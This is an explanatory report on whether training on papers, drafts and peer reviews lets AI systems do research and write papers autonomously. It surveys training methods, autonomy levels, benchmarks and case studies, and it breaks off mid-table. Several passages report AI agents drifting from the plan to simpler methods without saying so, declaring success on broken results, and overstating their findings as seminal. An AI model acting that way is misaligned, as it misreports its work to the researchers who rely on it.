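# Does research-writing data enable AI systems to write scientific papers autonomously?

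## What are research-writing data, and what counts as writing a paper autonomously?

Research-writing data are the texts and records that researchers produce when they write scientific papers and that AI developers use to train language models. They include finished papers, earlier drafts and the changes between them, logs of typing in an editor, and the reviews that other scientists write before a paper is published. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can learn from all of these. Some systems built on these models now produce whole papers with little human help, for as little as $15 each according to the survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Cottereau, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Training on many papers may explain how the models do some parts of this work but not others, since writing the paper is only one part of the research.

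### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, which is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Today's models have billions of parameters. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers train a model in stages by adjusting its parameters.

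The first stage of training is pretraining. The parameters start out random, and the developer adjusts them over a vast quantity of text to make the token that actually came next more probable. For example, the model learns to assign a high probability to "reviewers" after "We thank the anonymous". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls the result a base model and says it is generally not yet fit for practical use. A base model given a question may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

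Continued pretraining trains a base model further, in the same way, on a chosen body of text. For example, a developer might train the model on a large collection of chemistry papers, making it more likely to continue "We stirred the mixture under" with "nitrogen".

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers to requests. The request could be to write an abstract for an attached paper, and the example answer would be the paper's published abstract.

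Preference training makes the better of two outputs more likely than the worse. If a judge compares two introductions to the same paper and prefers the one that gets to the problem sooner, training shifts the model towards introductions of that sort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, describes the standard procedure. People rank several answers from the fine-tuned model, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their rankings. The developer then trains the first model to earn high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting far from where it began. Another method, direct preference optimisation, takes less compute and needs no separate reward model.

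Training against a reward model is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The scorer can also be an ordinary program, such as a test that checks whether the model's code computes an average correctly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, says that it "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes". For example, a model that never proposes a control experiment earns no reward for running one.

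Developers combine the training stages in different ways. The developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two openly documented models, used supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can verify, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers often skip preference training for agents, which are models that act through tools such as a code editor or a search engine. Research-writing data can be used at almost any stage. Papers can serve as pretraining data, a draft and its revision can form a preference pair, and review scores can be used to train a reward model.

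### What the data record and what they leave out

Finished papers are the most plentiful kind of research-writing data. A paper records a question, a method, some results and an argument, with citations, in a conventional order. It seldom records how the work went. *Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) lists failed experiments, abandoned approaches and corrected calculations among the things that stay in laboratory notebooks. Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, use the term "Storytelling Tax" for what is lost when researchers write up branching, backtracking work as a linear story.

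Liu and colleagues also describe an "Engineering Tax", the details that a reviewer doesn't need but anyone repeating the work does. To measure it, they used 8,921 requirements that experts had already drawn up for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers from 2024. They checked each requirement against the text of its paper and found only 45.4% fully specified. For requirements about writing code, the share was 37.3%. Missing hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher fixes before training a model, made up about a quarter of all the gaps. The count excludes the code that many authors release with their papers, so a model trained on both would have more of these details to learn from.

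The gaps also skew toward failed experiments, because journals prefer positive results. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that a model trained on the literature inherits this bias, and that adding more papers of the same kind cannot remove it. Its best evidence is a 2016 chemistry experiment in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failed syntheses chose conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds, and did so more successfully than experienced chemists. The failed syntheses therefore held usable knowledge that was missing from the journals. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) adds that a literature short of failed experiments "under-teaches falsification" because it has few examples of researchers giving up a hypothesis when the evidence went against it.

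Revision histories record a little of the process. *CASIMIR* (Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues, 2024) collects successive versions of 15,646 articles from OpenReview, a website where conferences handle submissions and post reviews. It averages about 3.5 versions per article and contains 5.2 million individual edits. A classifier labelled each edit with a probable intention. About 42% changed the content, 23% fixed grammar or typing errors, 20% concerned format and 15% improved the language. These shares are rough, since the classifier agreed with a manual check only about 81% of the time. The collection also replaces every equation, figure and table with a tag, so a corrected result is visible only if the sentences around it changed too. The history begins with the first upload, when the authors have usually done most of the research.

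A record of edits also doesn't show why each one was made. In *Metag*, Sundar, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to connect reviewers' comments to the exact edits that answered them. In one case, a reviewer questioned a comparison of training speed, and the authors inserted "(64 vs. 256 epochs)" in the relevant sentence. Finding such links is hard. Each comment comes with more than 900 differences between the two versions of the paper, of which about seven are relevant, and two annotators picked exactly the same set only 37% of the time. The finished dataset has 349 examples.

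Keystroke logs record writing in even finer detail. For example, *ScholaWrite*, a 2025 dataset, records the changes ten graduate students made in an online editor and labels each change with the writer's intention. It does not include what the students read, discussed or tried outside the editor. Process data is the part of research-writing data that records how a paper came about. It consists of revision histories and keystroke logs, along with any plans or stated intentions that come with them.

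Peer reviews add judgements of papers to research-writing data. A typical OpenReview record contains the submission, the reviewers' comments and scores, the authors' reply (the rebuttal), a senior reviewer's summary and the decision. *Re2* (2025), a dataset for training models to review papers and respond to reviews, contains 14,830 initial submissions and 53,818 rebuttals and discussions, with separate ratings for soundness, presentation and contribution.

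In peer-review records from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ICLR and NeurIPS, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, later versions may have overwritten the first drafts and first scores, as Lu (2026) points out in *From peer review nuances to best practices*. A dataset may then pair a reviewer's complaint with a paper whose authors have already fixed the fault, and a model trained on such pairs learns to complain about faults that are not there. At EMNLP 2025, a language-technology conference that kept every version, reviewers changed the overall score in 29.7% of reviews after the rebuttal. A good score also does not establish that the result is true. Reviewers mostly judge what the authors wrote down, so their scores miss many of the problems that the paper itself misses.

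### The form of a paper without the research

SCIgen, a program from 2005, shows how little research it takes to produce something that looks like a paper. Jeremy Stribling, Dan Aguayo and Max Krohn wrote it as graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It generates random computer-science papers with graphs, figures and citations, and it uses no language model. According to its web page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, it works from a hand-written context-free grammar, and its aim is "to maximize amusement, rather than coherence". Such a grammar is a list of replacement rules. One rule might expand "claim" into "we show that [system] and [system] are incompatible", and others fill the brackets with terms such as "distributed hash tables". The program applies randomly chosen rules until only words remain.

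A conference, WMSCI 2005, accepted one SCIgen paper and rejected another. The acceptance is weak evidence that such papers can pass peer review, because the conference took the paper without review, according to MIT News' *How three MIT students fooled the world of scientific journals*. It withdrew the authors' invitation once the hoax was public. Later cases are stronger evidence. In 2014 the publishers Springer and IEEE removed more than 120 SCIgen papers from their databases after the computer scientist Cyril Labbé reported them, and Springer confirmed that its proceedings had gone through peer review. Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers* quotes one paper whose stated aim was "disproving that spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact".

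In *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* (2021), Labbé and Guillaume Cabanac later searched more widely and found 243 such papers from 19 publishers. The publishers had formally retracted 12 and silently removed 34, but still offered the other 197 without any warning. That is only about 75 per million papers in computing and information science. Labbé considered the nonsense easy to spot, so apparently nobody at some venues had read the papers. Language models write sentences that do make sense together, which leaves a careless reader with even fewer signs that a machine wrote the paper. Neither a paper's appearance nor its acceptance at a venue can establish whether a machine did research.

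### Three levels of autonomy

The meaning of "writing a paper autonomously" depends on what a person provides at the start. At the write-up level, a person supplies the results, and the system has to understand them and write the paper. For example, a biologist gives the system a table of growth rates for two yeast strains, some figures and notes on the method, and gets back a manuscript.

At the assigned-question level, a person sets the question and the system does both the study and the writing. For example, a person might ask whether removing punctuation from training text makes a small language model worse at arithmetic. The system would have to design the comparison, write the code, train the models, interpret the results and report them. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide for mathematics and machine learning, describes a similar arrangement. The researcher provides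 a question and a plan, including what has already failed, and the agent runs one experiment after another without waiting for approval. The researcher still checks in occasionally and redirects the agent, partly because it may spend too long on an unproductive approach.

At the own-question level, the system also chooses what to study. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, built a system that receives only a broad area, such as societal problems that can be studied with open data. An agent writes a dozen or more candidate questions, discards those that fail a set of checks, selects one, carries out the study on a laptop and writes the paper. In one development run, it chose to study the monitoring of PFAS, a family of persistent industrial chemicals, in drinking water. A system is end-to-end if it does everything from choosing a question to finishing the paper,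 including the experiments or proofs.

Even here, a person may steer more than it seems. Fujimura distinguishes between setting the area, choosing the question and selecting which outputs to show. In the published demonstrations of The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI and its partners, people still set the area and selected the outputs. Fujimura's instructions first named computer science as the field, and the agent mostly chose to study computer systems and AI tools. When Fujimura dropped the field and added a sentence about societal problems, 14 of the next 15 candidate questions were about society. Other parts of the instructions also changed, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a sentence or two can largely determine what an "autonomous" system works on.

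Other authors classify autonomy differently. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *From Automation to Autonomy*, distinguish tool, analyst and scientist, mainly by how much of the research process the model completes with little intervention. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) instead classifies systems by who checks the work. On its scale, a pipeline can run from idea to manuscript and still count as "human-verified" execution, because people have to judge whether the result is valid and new. This test is stricter, and more useful to anyone who has to rely on the resulting paper.

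Autonomy is also separate from quality. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, rates autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5 and notes that a system at level 3 may make an important discovery while one at level 5 produces trivial or incorrect work. SCIgen is an extreme example, since it needs no direction after one click but discovers nothing. People often use "AI scientist" for any AI system meant to do research end to end. King reserves the term for systems that form hypotheses, test them and revise them based on the results, and warns that a language model that writes a research paper does not automatically qualify.

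So the question of whether research-writing data enable AI systems to write papers autonomously is really three questions:

- Do the data improve writing? A fair test gives the same results to two versions of a model, only one of which has trained on the data, and compares the manuscripts.
- Do they improve research ability? Here better prose counts for nothing, and the evidence has to come from better plans, experiments or proofs.
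- Do they reduce the need for human direction? That requires a count of the decisions people still make, from the choice of area to the final check.

Training on reviews might make a model's introductions clearer without improving its experiments. A system can also need less human direction without any new training. Fujimura, for example, gave an off-the-shelf coding agent about 7,300 words of instructions, along with written procedures for choosing a question and for review. But the commercial models it ran on had almost certainly been trained on scientific papers already, and a run like this cannot show how much that training contributed.

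## What must an AI system be able to do to produce research on its own?

To get from a broad field to a finished paper, a system has to choose a question, check that nobody has already answered it, design a test, write and run the code or experiment, interpret the results correctly, notice its own errors, stay on task for days and communicate what it found. Published papers contain many examples of communicating findings but much less about most of the other abilities, and weakness in any one of them can spoil the paper. If a system got each of the eight right 90% of the time, and nothing later corrected its mistakes, it would get all eight right only about 43% of the time.

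Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work more finely. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up American jobs. Epoch AI's list for AI companies has more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Noticing errors and staying on task don't belong to any one phase, so a system may pass a test of each phase and still fail at a whole project.

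### Four attempts at a paper

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to have AI agents produce four machine-learning papers with as little help as possible. They chose machine learning because its experiments are entirely digital. Six agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, combined two published papers into an idea, turned it into testable hypotheses, planned the experiments, evaluated the output, revised the plan after a failure and outlined the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments, then wrote the paper from the outline. The agents had few tools beyond those for reading, writing and listing files and searching the web.

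People chose the four ideas, in most cases after asking the authors of the source papers what they thought. The attempts ended as follows:

- **Hanabi.** The idea was to train players of this cooperative card game to work with unfamiliar partners. The attempt failed during coding. The agent kept installing an outdated version of the game's software and wrote a simplified prototype instead of the planned method.
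- **Planning with a world model.** A world model is a neural network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. The agent was supposed to join one to a planning method called tree search, but replaced the tree search with something simpler. The test was also so easy that the new method and the baseline both scored perfectly.
- **A world model trained on meaning.** The idea was to train a world model to preserve what a vision model perceives in an image, rather than the pixels. The agent's version of the existing method performed 95% below its established level, so there was nothing sensible to compare the new method with.
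- **Detecting jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. The idea was to detect one by checking whether the chatbot's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning. This worked badly, and the revision agent proposed studying why. The resulting paper got into Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

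Three of the four reviewers, including the only human, rated the jailbreak paper a borderline accept. Trehan and Chopra had picked this idea because it looked feasible, even though that meant giving up some novelty. The project mostly required data analysis.

They list six recurring failures: the agents fell back on familiar tools from their training data, drifted from the plan towards something simpler, lost track of earlier decisions, declared success too soon, lacked practical knowledge of the field, and designed weak experiments. The study covered four ideas with one or two runs of each, which is too few to show how common any of these failures is. The models also date from 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The study is valuable for its detailed record of what went wrong, which most papers about AI scientists leave out.

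### Choosing a question

A poorly chosen question leads to a competent paper that nobody needs, or to one about a method that was unlikely to work. Even experts have trouble judging research ideas in advance, as Si, Hashimoto and Yang found in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier study, experts had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of other experts. The 2025 study tested what happened when people carried out the ideas.

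The team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea, without revealing its source. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. All of them concerned new ways of prompting language models. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper, and could change details such as the dataset but not the core method. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, out of 10, changed like this:

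| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up lower on all four, but that difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once. So the study is good evidence that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

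Most of the drop seems to come from reviewers seeing the results. When they read only a proposal, they often assumed that the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and small improvements. The researchers had also replaced expensive human evaluations with automatic ones in six of the AI proposals, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusion.

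Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and later work has automated the execution too. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a model's ideas about training language models into code and runs many of them in parallel. The system successfully ran over 90% of the pretraining ideas from two Claude 4.5 models, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026). Learning from the results was harder. When a model searched for better ideas by building on earlier results, progress tended to level off early. Reinforcement learning on the results improved the average idea but not the best one, because the model settled on simple ideas.

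Models also still lag behind experienced researchers at the related skill of judging other people's proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. These figures measure agreement with expert judgements made before anyone had run the experiments, and judgements of that kind held up poorly in the ideation–execution study.

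AI companies also leave most of these decisions to people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of the company's coding agents by Epoch AI's six phases. Every category of work grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the tokens. That share proves little on its own, since a decision takes far fewer words than the code that follows from it. Better evidence is OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goal.

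Papers contain the questions researchers chose, and citations give some idea of which choices other people found useful. But papers mostly leave out the questions researchers considered and dropped, so they give a model few examples of the comparisons it would have to make when choosing a question itself.

### Checking that the question is new

If this check fails, the paper presents a known result as a discovery or proposes something that others have already tried. Published papers do contain most of the information needed for this check. A model still has to search them, because its training data end at some date and it may not remember obscure papers published before then.

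An AI system that searches the literature can still miss failed attempts or misread the papers it finds. When Trehan and Chopra sent the idea of training a world model on meaning to the researchers behind the source papers, one replied that it was among the first things they had tried. In that researcher's experience, such methods can lose the fine detail that an agent needs to control its movements. Abandoned attempts like this often go unpublished, so a search won't find them. In the Hanabi attempt, the agent had the relevant paper but misread its section on future work as a call to handle entirely new partners, which the authors had not meant.

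A reference list also shows only the papers the authors kept. Trehan and Chopra point out that nobody records the reading that led to the list, and that learning which papers to ignore may be the more important skill. An AI reviewer may not make up for a weak search. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work that found that reviews written by language models focus on technical validity and cover novelty less than experts' reviews do.

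### Designing the test

The first world-model attempt used a test that could not tell a good method from a bad one. The agents compared two methods in FrozenLake, a small grid world, and neither ever suffered the catastrophe that the new method was supposed to prevent. A careless paper could still report that the new method "matches the baseline". The agents also used only one random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of a run, so they could not measure how much the results varied by chance.

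A model can learn from methods sections that an experiment needs a baseline, several random seeds and perhaps an ablation, which removes one component to see how much it mattered. It learns less about how to choose between two reasonable designs, because authors usually describe only the one they kept. Some developers therefore train models on research plans extracted from papers.

By October 2026 the best models had become very good at one part of this job, which is choosing experiments efficiently once someone has given them a problem. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this skill in *TasteVal*. To separate it from coding skill, they had the model under test, the Researcher, describe each experiment in words, while a second agent, the Coder, wrote the code, ran it and reported back. The Coder was Claude Opus 4.8 in every run. The Researcher used each report to propose the next experiment,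 until it had used 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, or 120 hours had passed in total.

The eight tasks were new and unpublished, and covered topics such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. They used the same Coder and budgets, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

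The main measure is a ratio of computing time. If the best expert attempt needed 40 chip-hours to reach a given score and the model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differ greatly between tasks, and Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight. The comparison favors the experts in one respect, since it sets the model's average over six runs against the best human attempt.

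The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores, ignoring how long they took, have doubled only about every 14.6 months. The models' speed in reaching a good result is therefore improving much faster than the quality of their final results.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. Most of the stronger ones combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions didn't either, so humans showed no clear advantage here, at least on problems of this size.

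The tasks are easier than most research because each has a score that the Coder can compute quickly and the Researcher can try to improve directly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see their scores. With only four tasks, the drop is not statistically significant.

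More importantly, TasteVal gives the system the research question. Its result is therefore compatible with OpenAI's account of people setting the priorities, because a system can be excellent at finding the next experiment without having a good way to decide which problem is worth studying. People also chose the problem and the scoring rubric when Anthropic studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, but the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

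### Writing and running the experiment

Coding failures can be hard to see in the finished paper. In the tree-search attempt, training completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. Claude Code treated the slowness as an error and replaced the method with a simpler one. If no one had checked, the paper could have described an algorithm that the code did not implement.

Papers alone are poor training data for this work because they leave out the details that Liu and colleagues counted. Public code supplies many of these details, but models also learn practices from it that go out of date. In the Hanabi attempt, the agent kept returning to the old game library even after the researchers told it to use another, and it attributed unrelated errors to the replacement.

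But a program can score code automatically, so a developer can reward a model for working code without a record of how any human wrote it. Progress has been correspondingly fast. Anthropic reports that success on CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce a paper's results from its code and data, rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later. In one of the company's own tests, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

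AI systems score lower in other sciences, which have their own software and conventions. The Terminal-Bench team's first set of scientific tasks contains 70 workflows from fields including the life, physical and Earth sciences. The strongest model the team tested, Claude Opus 5, completed 30% of them.

### Reading the results and noticing errors

A common mistake in reading results is to treat luck as progress and report a small improvement that would disappear if someone ran the experiment again. In the TasteVal transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts with the strongest runs first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Models can be more efficient than the experts but worse at judging whether an improvement is real.

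Trehan and Chopra saw cruder mistakes from their older models. The agents reported success when the output was plainly broken, partly because they evaluated experiments by reading the coding agent's summary instead of the raw logs. Trehan and Chopra suspect preference training is to blame, since it rewards models for being agreeable and positive, but they did not test this.

A model can learn the conventions of careful interpretation, such as error bars and significance tests, from papers. But papers seldom include the raw output or the first wrong reading that the authors later corrected, so a model that has seen only the final version has little practice at correcting such mistakes.

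The same gap is worse for bugs. In the second world-model attempt, the code passed zeros to the learning program instead of the real rewards, so part of the program had nothing to learn from. Another line stopped the new training signal from reaching the part of the model it was supposed to improve. Neither bug would be visible in a paper. A reader would see an ordinary table with a weak baseline, and if the new method happened to do better, the table would appear to show that it worked.

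Records of how authors found such bugs mostly stay in notebooks and code histories. A separate checking step can help without new training. For example, the agent that evaluated the tree-search experiment noticed that the algorithm no longer matched its name.

Newer models are better at seeing when a line of work has gone wrong. Anthropic picked 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the model's step with the researcher's. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, these figures show improvement between models, but not that the models have better judgement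 than the researchers.

### Staying on task for days

A project that takes days involves hundreds of small decisions, and later work has to be consistent with earlier decisions. Trehan and Chopra's coding agent would invent new settings for an experiment instead of looking up the ones in the plan. It also called its own functions incorrectly after forgetting how it had defined them. Errors like these may lead to a paper with a table that compares runs made under different conditions, or a methods section that describes the plan instead of what actually ran. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tested agents on real AI research problems, found that the agents were also bad at starting several experiments at once and keeping track of them.

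Papers and revision histories leave out nearly all of this coordination. Complete logs of long projects would be more useful, and companies whose researchers work through agents all day can now collect them.

Even so, the length of tasks that models can finish has grown quickly. Length is usually measured by how long a task would take a skilled person. Trehan and Chopra's paper cited about 2 hours 40 minutes for one of the best models at the time, at a 50% success rate. Anthropic puts Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, at 12 hours and Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. These are mostly software tasks with a clear end, which research often lacks.

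In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By this definition, the system falls below the assigned-question level of autonomy, because a person may keep directing it during the work.

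OpenAI's own data suggest that people often intervene. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The count covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish, and another AI agent did the classifying. It also doesn't measure how much each intervention mattered, since a brief clarification may count the same as help that got a stuck agent working again.

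According to the most quoted figure in the announcement, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. This figure measures how long agents ran, in units of eight hours, not how much they produced. If a researcher leaves three agents running for a workday and two of them chase a bug that doesn't exist, that still counts as three agent-workdays. OpenAI warns that research as a whole probably won't speed up as fast as its agent use grows, because the steps hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

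METR, an independent evaluator, examined AI's contribution to research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mainly because AI was helping researchers. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model.

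### Communicating the findings

Published papers are most useful for this last ability. They contain millions of examples of how to state a problem, describe a method and present a table, and a language model learns these conventions from ordinary pretraining. The remaining failures come largely from the earlier stages. Trehan and Chopra's writing agent tended to consult only the most recent files, and produced a draft that read like a list of experiments without explaining their purpose. It also described its work as the first of its kind and as a seminal contribution, regardless of the results.

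People therefore edited the drafts twice. In the first round, they worked with Claude Code to improve continuity and flow, because the drafts were technically accurate but mechanical. In the second, they toned down overly optimistic claims. They had also needed to point out broken output and statistically insignificant results that the agents had missed, and they made sure the limitations section reported such problems.

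The conference asked authors to declare how much of the work AI had done. Trehan and Chopra put the writing in the highest category, at least 95% AI, and described the human part as a final check with minor copy-editing. That rating overstates the AI's autonomy, because people decided how strong the paper's claims could be, though it may be fair as a share of the words.

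## What does a model learn from the text of finished papers?

Developers usually mix scientific papers with web pages, books and code in pretraining, which makes it hard to tell what the papers contribute. Three projects give a clearer view. Two of them trained models mostly on papers, and the third took a model trained without papers, trained it further on them, and measured the difference.

### Galactica

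Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, in November 2022. Its training corpus had 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million papers (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, *Galactica*, 2022). The rest was mostly code, reference works and scientific databases. The largest version had 120 billion parameters and was trained for just over four passes through the corpus.

Taylor and colleagues wanted Galactica to replace the search engine, which only points scientists to documents. A scientist could instead ask Galactica for an equation, a summary or a literature review, and it would answer from what it had learned in training. It learned a lot of facts. Given the names of 434 well-known equations, it wrote 68.2% of them correctly, compared with 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3. The two models differ in many ways besides their training data, so training on papers may not explain the whole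 gap.

Galactica also learned where citations go. In its training text, each citation appeared as a title and an author's name between two markers, so the model could produce a reference at the right point in a sentence. On passages from papers it had not trained on, it named the original reference 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search program. But Galactica wrote each title token by token instead of looking it up, so it could also write a convincing title for a paper that doesn't exist. Taylor and colleagues found that their smaller models were more prone to this with titles than with coded identifiers, but they used titles because these gave more accurate citations overall.

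Users found that Galactica produced text that sounded plausible but was false, and sometimes offensive, and Meta took the public demo down on 17 November, after three days. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Joelle Pineau, a head of AI research at Meta, said the company wanted to make sure nobody was misled into using it. She said people had expected a product that would write their papers, and that this was never the intent. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described Galactica differently, as "designed to help scientists write scientific papers". Taylor and colleagues had used it to suggest citations and topics for their paper, and to help write the abstract and conclusion.

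Galactica's failure follows from pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting the words likely to come next in a paper. "The treatment halved the relapse rate" and "the treatment doubled the relapse rate" are about equally good scientific prose, and only the trial data can show which is true. The researchers had those data when they chose the verb. A model trained on their paper gets the verb without the data, and when it writes about a new treatment, it has nothing to check its own verb against. Selecting the corpus more carefully doesn't remove this problem, because a model can still combine true sentences into a false one.

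Training on papers did not cause Galactica to make things up, since ChatGPT, released two weeks later, also made things up. Pineau said that Galactica did so less than other models because of the scientific literature it was trained on, but VentureBeat gives no figures for this.

### What a small model gets from raw papers

A model can now learn the style of a scientific paper without the resources of a large company. In *ArXiv-to-Model*, Gupta (2026), an independent researcher, trained a model with 1.36 billion parameters on 52 billion tokens. Most of the text came from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or alongside journal publication. Gupta used LaTeX files, the source code in which mathematicians and physicists write their papers. Training took 5,000 to 8,000 chip-hours on two A100s, an older data-centre chip. That is roughly three and a half to five and a half months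 of continuous use.

Much of the work was in preparing the text. Gupta kept papers from mathematics, computer science and parts of physics and statistics, removed withdrawn and very short ones, and stripped out figures and reference lists. A filter meant to remove papers in other languages also rejected some English ones because they contained so many formulas, and other papers were lost because their source files were damaged. Gupta needed 24 runs to find settings that worked, and a trial on a tenth of the data gave unstable results.

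The finished model handles mathematical notation, LaTeX and formal scientific style well. Like other base models, it does not follow instructions.

Gupta evaluated the model mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not trained on. The model scored about 4.2, meaning it was on average as uncertain about the next token as if choosing among about four equally likely ones. This is good evidence that it learned how papers are worded, but Gupta acknowledges that it does not show whether the model can reason correctly or write a valid proof.

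### A model that had not trained on papers

To find out what papers add beyond style, a developer needs a model that hasn't trained on them, but most available models have. If a model that has already trained on papers doesn't improve after training on more, the additional papers may be useless, or the model may already have learned what they contain.

In *Data Darwinism*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained two models from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their training collection had 5.37 trillion tokens of web pages, code and mathematics, but no scientific papers or academic books. The models still learned some science, since web pages discuss medicine and physics. The main experiments used versions trained on 930 billion tokens from this collection.

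Each model then continued pretraining on another 600 billion tokens, in two versions. The baseline version received more of the same web pages, code and mathematics. In the science version, half of the tokens came from scientific literature, about two-thirds of it papers and one-third books. Both versions trained for equally long, so extra training cannot explain the science version's advantage, but the books may have contributed to it as well as the papers.

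Before training, the team processed the literature in six steps, which they number L0 to L5:

- **L0, collecting.** The team gathered scanned books and papers from public websites, and added existing collections such as arXiv and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers.
- **L1, converting.** A model that can read images of pages turned the scans into text.
- **L2, filtering by rule.** Simple programs removed duplicates, which made up 22% of the documents, then very short, garbled and non-English files.
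- **L3, filtering by model.** A small language model labelled each document by type and subject, and the team dropped types with no educational value, such as advertisements.
- **L4, cleaning.** GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, deleted contents pages, reference lists and page numbers, and repaired broken words and formulas. Its instructions were to preserve the academic content.
- **L5, expanding.** Qwen3-235B, a larger model from Alibaba, rewrote papers for "a bright but novice audience". It filled in the reasoning behind phrases such as "it follows that", explained technical terms and made up analogies. The team did not expand the books.

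One of their examples comes from a physics paper by Lees, Poireau and colleagues (2011), *Search for CP Violation in the Decay τ- → π- K^0_S (≥0π0)ν_τ*. The physicists studied tau particles, which are heavy relatives of the electron, and looked for decays that produce a K-short, a particle that quickly breaks up into two pions. The passage explains which particle tracks they kept:

| | Published paper | Text before expansion | Text after expansion |
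|---|---|---|---|
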